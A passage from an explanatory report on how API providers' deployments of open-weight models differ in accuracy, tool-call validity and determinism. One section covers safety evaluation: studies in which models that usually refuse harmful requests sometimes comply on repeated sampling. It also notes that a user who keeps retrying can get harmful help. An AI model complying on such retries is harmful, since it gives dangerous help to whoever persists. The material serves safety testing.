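The formula probably overstates the noise when all endpoints answer the same questions, because it treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 16% wrong and has an even chance on the remaining 14%. Its average is still 77%, but only its score on the last group varies from run to run, and the standard error drops to 1.3 points. A six-point gap between two runs would then be unlikely to occur by chance.

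Epoch AI's own experiment suggests that the noise for gpt-oss-120b is closer to the larger figure. Epoch AI ran the model at high reasoning effort and varied the prompt and temperature, whose defaults differ between popular evaluation programs. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one unchanged setup varied by about as much.

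The AIME results of August 2025 are more reliable. A single run of 30 problems has a standard error of about 4.6 points for a score of 93.3%. Over 32 runs, the standard error of the average is below one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain Azure's deficit of 13 points. Amazon's drop from 83.3% to 80.0% between the two dates is less certain, because it is a difference of one problem in the median, and a small random shift can move a median by that much.

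### Comparing endpoints with a trusted copy

Even a reliable difference between two providers does not show which one is serving the model correctly. The developer's own API is an obvious standard, but Epoch AI points out that it often has weaker data security guarantees than other providers, so evaluators may not want to send it private test questions. They can also run the official weights themselves, but this requires expensive hardware.

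Artificial Analysis has run reference deployments for its Endpoint Accuracy Index since 4 August 2026, starting with gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each deployment follows the developer's instructions and uses the recommended precision, and Artificial Analysis publishes the commands that start the server. The first three each ran on eight Nvidia B200 processors, according to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. The gpt-oss-120b reference keeps most of the model in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, because OpenAI released it that way.

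Three tests count equally. BFCL-500 has 500 tool-calling tasks, including some where the model should call no tool. HLE-250 has 250 of the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic problems that often require long reasoning. AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about sets of long documents, with around 100,000 tokens of input per question. Badly formatted tool calls affect BFCL-500, a low output limit mostly affects HLE-250, and a short context window affects AA-LCR-25.

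The index divides an endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and averages the three results. If *s* is the endpoint's score and *r* the reference's, then

$$I = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1}+\frac{s_2}{r_2}+\frac{s_3}{r_3}\right)$$

At the launch, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, which is 59% of the reference's 37%. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86, which looks like a modest loss. The 59% matters more than the index to a customer whose application depends on tool calls, while a customer who never uses tools would lose nothing.

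To decide which differences are real, Artificial Analysis repeats each test several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeats, including the reference's own. An endpoint is at parity if the interval contains 100, and below the reference if the whole interval is below 100. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the November update, reports an average interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. With an interval of that size, an endpoint at 96 is at parity and one at 95 is below the reference. Parity therefore means that the tests found no reliable difference, and an endpoint with erratic results can reach it more easily because its interval is wider.

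The update narrowed the intervals mainly by running the long-document test 25 times instead of 10. It also corrected the answers to two of the 25 questions. More repeats average out the noise between runs, but they cannot show whether the endpoints would rank differently on 25 other questions.

Artificial Analysis runs every endpoint at its highest reasoning mode and with the longest output and context it supports. This is the fairest way to compare endpoints, but customers who use the default settings may get worse results than those in the index. The index also leaves out refusals and other safety behaviour. In Durner's security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, results sometimes differed by ten points or more between a consumer graphics card running one program and a data-centre card running another, which is some reason to test safety behaviour separately. Because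 the card and the program changed together, it is unclear which caused the difference.

### Results in late 2026

In the tests of October and early November 2026, 24 of 103 endpoints scored below the reference:

| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
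| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |

Chance alone cannot account for this. If all 103 endpoints were as good as their references, the rule would wrongly place two or three of them below. But all endpoints for a model share one reference, so their errors are not independent. None of the 26 GLM-5.3 endpoints reached 100. Either nearly all of them lose a little accuracy, or the reference had lucky runs that made them all look slightly worse. That much luck could push a borderline endpoint below the reference, but it cannot explain a score of 67.

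The most recent figures for gpt-oss-120b come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as of late November 2026. Cost and time are for an average task in the company's general intelligence benchmark. The last column gives the share of requests that failed in separate speed and reliability tests.

| Provider | Accuracy (reference = 100%) | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
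|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 | 11.2 | 3.4% |
| Nebius | 102% | $0.35 | 5.9 | 7.8% |
| Baseten | 100% | $0.24 | 6.6 | 0.9% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| Crusoe | 100% | $0.12 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| SambaNova | 99% | $0.49 | 3.0 | 2.2% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | $0.09 | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Scaleway | 98% | $0.39 | 10.3 | 0.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | $0.35 | 3.8 | 0.8% |
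| Parasail | 97% | $0.17 | 7.3 | 0.0% |
| Novita | 93% | $0.12 | 7.0 | 1.0% |
| Cerebras | 92% | $0.76 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 | 3.7 | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 | 16.6 | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 | 6.3 | 0.0% |

Amazon scored near the bottom in August 2025 but now has the highest score. Together AI, which shared first place then, is now second from last. Some of this change may come from the tests, since the AIME involves neither tools nor long documents, and an endpoint that mishandles both can still do well on it.

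Price is a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave is the cheapest provider and matches the reference, while Together AI charges almost five times as much per task and scores 81%. DeepInfra scored 98% for accuracy but failed almost a third of requests in the reliability tests. If it had failed at that rate under Epoch AI's rule, it would probably have ranked among the worst providers.

### Where the accuracy goes

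Output limits cause the largest losses. When the index began, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits scored at most half as much as the reference on HLE-250. The same happened with its successor, GLM-5.3: the reference scored 63.6%, an endpoint limited to 32,000 tokens scored 24.8%, and one limited to 16,384 scored 7.6%. Two endpoints for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash stopped at about 32,000 tokens, and about half of their HLE-250 responses reached that limit before giving an answer. A limit of this size wouldn't affect short tasks such as summarising an email.

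On some endpoints, the model reasons less even though it has enough room to reason fully. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. Neither cut off any output, but they scored about 48.5% on HLE-250, compared with 55.4% for the reference. Artificial Analysis also found that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints reasoned far less than others at the same nominal effort. Losing the effort setting, as Azure did in 2025, would have this effect, but Artificial Analysis does not give a cause.

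Tool calls can fail even when the model chooses the right tool and the right values. Two endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers, although the tool's description defined them as text. If the ID were "00417", the conversion would drop the leading zeros and the booking system would find nothing. These endpoints scored about 50% on BFCL-500, against 59.1% for the reference, but were within two points of it on the other tests. Among the GLM-5.3 endpoints, one dropped some arguments, another corrupted their names, and a third sent structured arguments as plain text. Kimi K2 had similar tool-call problems at third-party providers in 2025.

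The choice of interface can also affect benchmark scores. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one modelled on OpenAI's.

Lower precision does little damage in these tests. The developer's version of GLM-5.3 Flash uses 8-bit weights, yet all three endpoints that serve it in a 4-bit format were at parity, with scores from 97.2 to 104.2. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, an earlier listing for GLM-5.2, includes one 4-bit endpoint at 100% (Nebius) and another at 73% (DeepInfra), so the number format alone evidently doesn't determine the result. One endpoint in the November tests scored below the reference on both reasoning and long documents without cutting off answers or visibly reasoning less.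 Lower precision could explain the loss, but Artificial Analysis found no cause.

Providers can agree closely, as they do on DeepSeek's models. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro were at parity when the index began. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, a German-language listing, has nine providers scoring between 97% and 107% of the reference. DeepSeek itself scored highest and was also the cheapest. A score of 107% is possible because the reference is itself a careful installation of the model, which may fall short of the best the weights can do.

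### Why providers serve models differently

Providers have good commercial reasons for many of these choices. Lower precision lets the same hardware serve more customers or answer faster. The KV cache grows with every token and stays in memory until the response finishes, so an output limit stops a few very long requests from crowding out the others. On GLM-5.2, the DeepInfra endpoint that scored 73% was also the cheapest, and some customers may think the lower price is worth the lower score. They can only make that choice if they know about the loss, and a provider that sets a lower output limit than it advertises denies them the choice.

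Less reasoning can also make an endpoint look better than it is, because the customer pays for fewer tokens and gets the answer sooner. When the index launched, the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Artificial Analysis now includes only endpoints with an accuracy of at least 90% in a chart of cost against speed for GLM-5.3 Flash.

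Many of the faults are plain mistakes, and providers often fix them quickly once someone points them out. Azure and Groq both reached the top score within five days in August 2025. But in November 2026, 15 months after gpt-oss-120b became available, five of its 16 endpoints were still below the reference. All 22 endpoints for the much newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were at parity.

Artificial Analysis repeats its tests on a schedule and when a provider asks, and it shows the latest result. This lets a provider show that it has fixed a bug. It may also make the published scores slightly too high, because providers have a reason to request a retest after an unluckily low score but not after a luckily high one.

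Developers are partly responsible. Willison observed that they tend to release weights with loose instructions for one platform and leave other companies to work out the rest. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, adding a compatibility test to the model's public code so providers could check, among other things, whether they had set up tool calling correctly. A year later, some endpoints still handled tool calls badly.

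## Kimi K2 and failed tool calls at outside providers

Several gpt-oss-120b providers had problems with tool calls. With Kimi K2, the problems were serious enough that its developer, Moonshot AI, published a test for tool calls. Many customers use Kimi K2 in agents, which can't do their job if the calls fail, even when the model reasons well.

Moonshot AI's *use kimi api to complete tool calls* explains how tool calls work. The application sends the conversation and a description of each tool, which lists its arguments and their types in a notation called JSON Schema. The chat template has to present these as in training. The model then either answers directly or calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a common data format. The server's parser has to extract the call, and the server marks the response "tool_calls" instead of "stop". The application runs the tool and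 returns the result under the call's ID. Later requests include this history, so the template also has to reproduce old calls correctly.

A call can make perfect sense and still get lost. Suppose Kimi K2 looks up tomorrow's weather in Lisbon with a tool named "search" and writes this ID and these arguments:

`search:2   {"queries": ["Lisbon weather tomorrow"]}`

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on that engine, gives `search:2` as an example of a tool call ID that vLLM's parser rejected. The call used the right tool and valid arguments, but Kimi K2's official format requires the ID `functions.search:2`, and the parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop. Since `search:2` has no full stop, the parser stopped with an error and vLLM discarded the whole call.

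The risk of failure compounds over a long task. If an agent needs ten valid calls in a row and cannot retry, it completes all ten about 20% of the time when each call has an 85% chance of being valid, and about 90% of the time when each has a 99% chance.

### Agreement with the official endpoint

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) sends 4,000 requests to an endpoint and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. It reports two measures. Trigger similarity is the extent to which the endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. It is an F1 score:

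$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of requests on which both endpoints call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the provider does, and *FN* the number on which only the official API does. Suppose the official API calls a tool on 10 of 20 requests, and a provider calls one on 8, 6 of them among those 10. Then *TP* is 6, *FP* is 2 and *FN* is 4, so F1 is 12/18, or 66.7%. The formula doesn't include the 8 requests on which neither calls a tool.

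Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's calls that fit the tool descriptions. If one of the 8 calls gives a number where the description requires text, schema accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. Neither measure reflects whether the call was sensible. If the user asks about Lisbon and the model searches for the weather in Porto, the call can still count as valid and as a match.

Moonshot tested two versions of the model on 15 November 2025. It ran K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, at temperature 1.0 with an output limit of 64,000 tokens, and K2-0905, the September release, at temperature 0.6. These are the schema accuracies for endpoints that appear in both lists, including plain installations of the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang:

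| Endpoint | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Infinigence | 99.9% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together AI | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |

With around 1,900 calls per endpoint, chance could explain a gap of one or two points, but not a gap of 15. A provider's results with one model don't reliably predict its results with another. DeepInfra made no format errors with K2-0905, but about one in eight of its K2 Thinking calls was invalid on the same date. For the K2 Thinking test, Moonshot reached several providers, including Together AI and Chutes, through OpenRouter, so some faults may lie in the connection, as with the lost effort setting at Amazon Bedrock.

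F1 scores need a different standard, because the official API's own results vary between runs. When Moonshot AI ran it repeatedly on K2 Thinking, F1 averaged 76%, and the company set 73% as the lowest acceptable score. NovitaAI just missed this with 72.2%. Chutes scored 68.1%, barely above the roughly 66% that an endpoint would get by calling a tool on every request. Chutes called a tool 3,657 times, while the official API did so 1,958 times.

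The threshold for K2-0905 was 80%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made only 644 calls, about half as many as the official API. Groq scored 69.5%, even though all its calls were valid. One possible reason is that a server can reject malformed calls before they are counted. A customer posted an example in the Groq forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*. The model had tried to check appointment times, but its output had a doubled opening marker and a stray Spanish word, and Groq returned an error instead of a call. Groq later wrote there that it had made its parser stricter in detecting failed calls, so that applications would know to retry.

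The K2-0905 endpoints from Together AI, AtlasCloud, Baseten and Volc all had schema accuracy between 72% and 73%, close to that of plain SGLang and vLLM installations. This suggests a shared cause in the software, and the engineer working on vLLM found a likely one.

### Three bugs between Kimi K2 and vLLM

The engineer loaded K2-0905 into vLLM version 0.11.0 and ran Moonshot's test, hoping to match the official API. The run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot. Most of the other requests ended with "stop", as they would if the model had answered without calling a tool.

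To find out whether the model or the software was at fault, the engineer formatted the prompts outside vLLM and sent it the finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the chat template. vLLM's prompts lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation instead of replying. Kimi K2's formatting function could add the marker, but it accepted that option only through a catch-all parameter for extra settings. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only options that a function named explicitly, so it dropped this one without a warning. Moonshot fixed the problem by naming the option in the model's configuration file. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template options through.

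The next bug affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When a model calls a tool without adding any text, its message has an empty text field, which vLLM converted into a list with one empty item. Kimi K2's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list literally, as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, into the prompt as part of the conversation. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

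The remaining bug had caused the loss of the `search:2` call. Kimi K2 tends to copy the format of IDs that appear earlier in a conversation. If an application imports history from another system, with IDs such as `search:0`, the model may write its next ID the same way. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming all old IDs before they reach the model, and the company advises providers to do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM. Fixing the two prompt bugs had already made wrong IDs much rarer.

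The engineer published one set of results from before the repairs and one from after, so each repair's effect on the score is unknown. The account describes the missing marker as the main cause of the failed calls.

| | Official API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |

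Schema accuracy fell after the repairs, even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, because the broken installation had rarely called a tool and most of its few calls were valid. Trigger similarity reflects the improvement better. It was at most about 33% before the repairs and 83.6% afterwards, above Moonshot's threshold.

In many of the 318 calls that still failed, the model called a tool that was not in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. The model itself makes this mistake, but customers of Moonshot's official API don't see it because a component called the Enforcer restricts the model to tokens that fit the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot was working with vLLM's developers to add one.

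The official score of 100% therefore measures the weights together with the Enforcer and the renaming of IDs. A provider that downloaded the weights and ran them on vLLM got neither. The 76.0% in the engineer's final run matches the figure for vLLM in Moonshot's November table, so the providers with similar scores may simply have lacked an Enforcer.

Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes related problems with a later model, Kimi K2.5. Some applications sent back earlier messages with an empty reasoning field, and the template printed the word "None" into the prompt. In other cases, the model produced its end marker while still reasoning and never reached the tool call. Fireworks stopped this by banning the end marker during reasoning, as the official API does.

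The ID problem also came back. In May 2026, shivamashtikar's *fix* (2026) made a customised copy of vLLM accept unfamiliar IDs from Kimi K2.6. If an ID does not contain a usable name, the patched parser compares the call's arguments with those of the available tools and picks the tool that matches. This can recover a call like the Lisbon search, but the parser could confuse two tools with similar arguments. The patch also gives each call a random new ID to prevent duplicates. Unless other software renames these IDs before the next request, the model will again receive IDs in the wrong format.

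### Six checks and fixed sampling settings

After the release of K2 Thinking, users also often told Moonshot that they were getting odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, attributes a significant portion of these to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own API, which also checks that applications send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

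This did not explain everything. On LiveBench, a general benchmark, Moonshot saw a stark difference between its own API and an outside one, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. The company therefore released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with six checks:

| Check | Faults it should expose |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | An API that does not enforce the required sampling settings |
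| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Basic failures in image handling, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about varied images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | KV cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers hide |
| Tool-call test from the first verifier | Calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | Failures over a complete agent task |

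The mathematics exam allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, so a small error in the KV cache can affect far more tokens than it would in a short reply. A full run of the verifier takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 processors each, or 240 processor-hours. A large provider can do this before a launch, but few customers would pay for it just to choose a supplier.

The parameter check takes very little compute. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* documents a version that sends short requests asking the model to say "OK". The endpoint must accept requests that use the required value of a setting and return an error for those that use a wrong value. An endpoint that silently replaced a wrong temperature with 1.0 would fail, even though its answers would be fine. An endpoint that returned all the right errors could still use the wrong temperature internally.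 The check covers only the provider's policy on settings, so the benchmarks have to catch faults in the output.

Fireworks disagrees with that policy. It defaults to Moonshot's recommended values for Kimi K2.5 but lets customers change them, as with its other models. Allowing changes should fail a strict parameter check, but Fireworks reports that it matched the official API on the verifier's benchmarks.

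Moonshot has kept the restriction for newer models. It fixes the temperature of Kimi K3 at 1.0, according to its documentation, and any other value for a fixed setting returns an error, according to its *models overview*. Tencent Cloud lists the same fixed values for Kimi models.

Fixed settings protect customers from a common mistake, but they also limit what evaluators can test. Nobody can use the official API to find out how Kimi K3 behaves at temperature zero, or whether a higher temperature makes it less reliable. Fixed settings can also make published results harder to reproduce. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, most of the company's own benchmark runs used a top-p of 1.0, but the parameter table for its API lists top-p for the same model as fixed at 0.95. The effect may be small, since a top-p of 0.95 removes only unlikely tokens, but outsiders cannot measure it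 through the API.

### A developer that tests its competitors

Moonshot AI sells access to the models it tests, so it competes with every provider that scores badly, and it uses the results in its marketing. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* links to the company's API next to the latest results and cites an evaluation by Andon Labs as confirming the API's advantage on tool calls. Its *benchmark best practice* tells evaluators to use the official API on the grounds that some other APIs are noticeably less accurate.

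The design of the test favours Moonshot too. Trigger similarity treats the official API's decisions as correct, so a provider loses points for skipping a pointless search that the official API made. Schema accuracy is less open to this objection, because whether a call fits the tool's description doesn't depend on who runs the test.

Outsiders can check much of the work. Moonshot published the code, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for an open-source evaluation program, includes half of the K2 Thinking requests (2,000) and the official API's decisions on them. The other half is not public, which makes it harder for providers to tune their endpoints to the test but also prevents outsiders from repeating it in full. Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check either, because it depends on a separate test environment.

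The repeat tests vary in independence. EvalScope reuses Moonshot's baseline, so any bias in that baseline would affect its results. Fireworks confirmed that an outside provider can match the official API, but it had a commercial interest in that result. 16x Eval found clear differences in quality between Kimi K2 providers, but it used only one writing task and one coding task, both its own. The best independent evidence is the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which does not rely on Moonshot's API and placed two Kimi K3 endpoints below its reference.

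The repairs on vLLM are stronger evidence that the test finds real faults. A missing marker or a discarded call is a defect whoever benefits from its discovery, and fixing the template helped every provider that used the new files. The repairs also weaken any claim that outside providers were simply careless, because Moonshot had to change its own configuration file and template to fix the two prompt bugs. A provider that installed the original release exactly as published would have had both bugs.

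## Refusal tests that change from run to run

A missing marker or a discarded tool call affects every run in the same way until someone fixes it. But even when the software works correctly, the same model may refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on the next. Much of this variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the server picks each token at random. Its picks depend on a seed, the starting number for its random number generator.

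*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025, measured how much the seed and temperature affect refusals. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label.

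Over all 20 answers, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. The table gives the share that flipped among the five answers at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

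Many of these flips are mild. More than half of the requests that flipped over the 20 answers never got a fully compliant one, only a mix of refusals and partial answers. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the overall flip rate drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of these 112 requests, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. It is debatable whether reciting a copyrighted passage is harmful, and the models' training may not have settled the question either.

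The row for temperature zero is odd because the server makes no random choices at that setting, so the seed should make no difference. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains part of the result. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently on different occasions. Larsen checked this on requests where a model's five answers were byte-identical, and found that the judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the model's other requests, it could have produced about 50 of the 81.

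But the text itself also changed. Llama 3.1 gave five identical answers for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%.

### What a single answer can tell

Many safety benchmarks collect one answer per request. Larsen collected 20 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B and had a larger Llama model label them. A single answer's label matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. When compared with the most common label among only the five answers at the same temperature, it matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

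Larsen recommends one answer at temperature zero, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or above for agreement of more than 97%. The last recommendation has little support, because comparing the majority of the five answers with itself always gives full agreement.

The majority label is also a strange standard for safety. If a model refuses a request in 17 of 20 runs and complies in the rest, the majority label is "refuse", and a test with only one run is scored as correct if that run is a refusal. Yet someone who sends the request has a 15% chance of getting help. For an evaluator who wants to know whether the model ever complies, the number of runs matters much more than Larsen's agreement figures suggest.

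If a failure has probability *p* on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Probability of failure per draw | 5 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

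A failure with a probability of 0.1% per draw has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100 draws and about a 63% chance in 1,000. An evaluator who sees no failure in 100 draws can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. Drawing that many answers for each of Larsen's 876 requests would require more than 2.6 million answers per model.

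The formula also shows that a flip rate depends on the number of answers sampled per request as well as on the model. A request with a 10% chance of compliance has about a 41% chance of flipping in five answers and an 88% chance in twenty. Larsen's percentages would have been higher with more seeds.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks (wording tricks meant to get around refusals). Each of five models answered each request once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A trained judge model scored every answer for harm.

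| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one draw | Requests with at least one, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of draws, but the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily as Angell and colleagues added draws at temperature 1. Adding draws can also change how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples but less safe beyond 1,000 draws per request.

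With so many draws, even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. False alarms on Olmo's answers must have been rarer than about one in 50,000, because only 17.9% of its requests had any answer that the judge labeled harmful. The judge may still do worse on other models, whose odd outputs at temperature 1 could be harder to score.

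Cruder scoring makes more obvious mistakes, such as counting useless text as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent each request 100 times and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Every request succeeded at least once by that rule, but some of the successful answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Rare failures matter when a model answers many requests. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model gets a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, with none on about 37% of days. No practical test of a single request would find a failure that rare.

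Differences between runs also matter when a user can keep trying. Larsen examined the 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, that produced at least one fully compliant answer. For half of these, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average to get one. An average of two attempts implies a compliance rate of around 50%, so this group consists largely of requests with which the model often complies. Rare failures are mostly missing because 20 answers are too few to find them.

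Lowering the temperature does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers at every temperature it tested and warns that three or fewer answers cannot show that a model is free of failures. Larsen recommends three answers at a low temperature, which may be enough to find the usual label but provides very little information about answers that differ from it.

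### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The differences that remain at temperature zero start with the way computers add. They store a number as a fixed count of digits plus a scale, much like scientific notation. With only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because there is no room for the rest. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10<sup>20</sup> are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> changes nothing. This makes the result depend on the order of the steps:

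$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, examined why the order changes. Graphics processors run many cores at once, and some programs add the cores' results in whatever order they finish. This was the common explanation, but the operations that produce a language model's output almost never work this way. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time.

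The size of the batch changes with how busy the server is. A busy server processes many requests together, and each core can compute whole sums. When few requests are waiting, there are not enough sums to keep all the cores occupied, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial results at the end. A sum of four numbers might be computed as *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right in a large batch and as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) in a small one. The rounding differs, which may change the last digits of the model's scores.

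A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. But a user controls only their own request. Other people's traffic determines the load and therefore the batch size, which determines the order in which the server adds numbers, so the result looks random to the user.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the effect of batching from ordinary run-to-run variation. They ran the same text through a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, twice on its own and once in a batch of 32. The two runs outside the batch agreed on the most likely next token at all 32,640 positions. In the batch, the most likely token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, which fits Wu and Xu's finding that rounding mainly changes near-ties.

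The number format made a large difference. In a precision test on another graphics processor, batching changed 320 top tokens in BF16, 45 in the finer 16-bit format FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. The effect of text length was less predictable. At 512 tokens, batching did not alter the gap between the top two scores at any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 had no effect either, but a batch of 16 altered the gap at 54% of positions. An evaluator who tested only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that load does not affect this model's answers.

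### From one token to a different text

If one token in every few hundred flips, most long answers will change. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched runs of five larger models with a repeatable reference, counting a flip only if the texts had matched up to that point. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was 0.48%, which gives a 300-token answer a 76% chance of at least one flip if flips are independent. For the same model, the replacement was one of the two most likely tokens in 94% of cases and one of the three most likely in all of them.

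Chu and colleagues also tracked the stored keys and values and found that rounding errors stayed small, without building up, until a token flipped. The errors then jumped because the model was continuing a different text from that point.

The two candidate words can have almost equal probabilities. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

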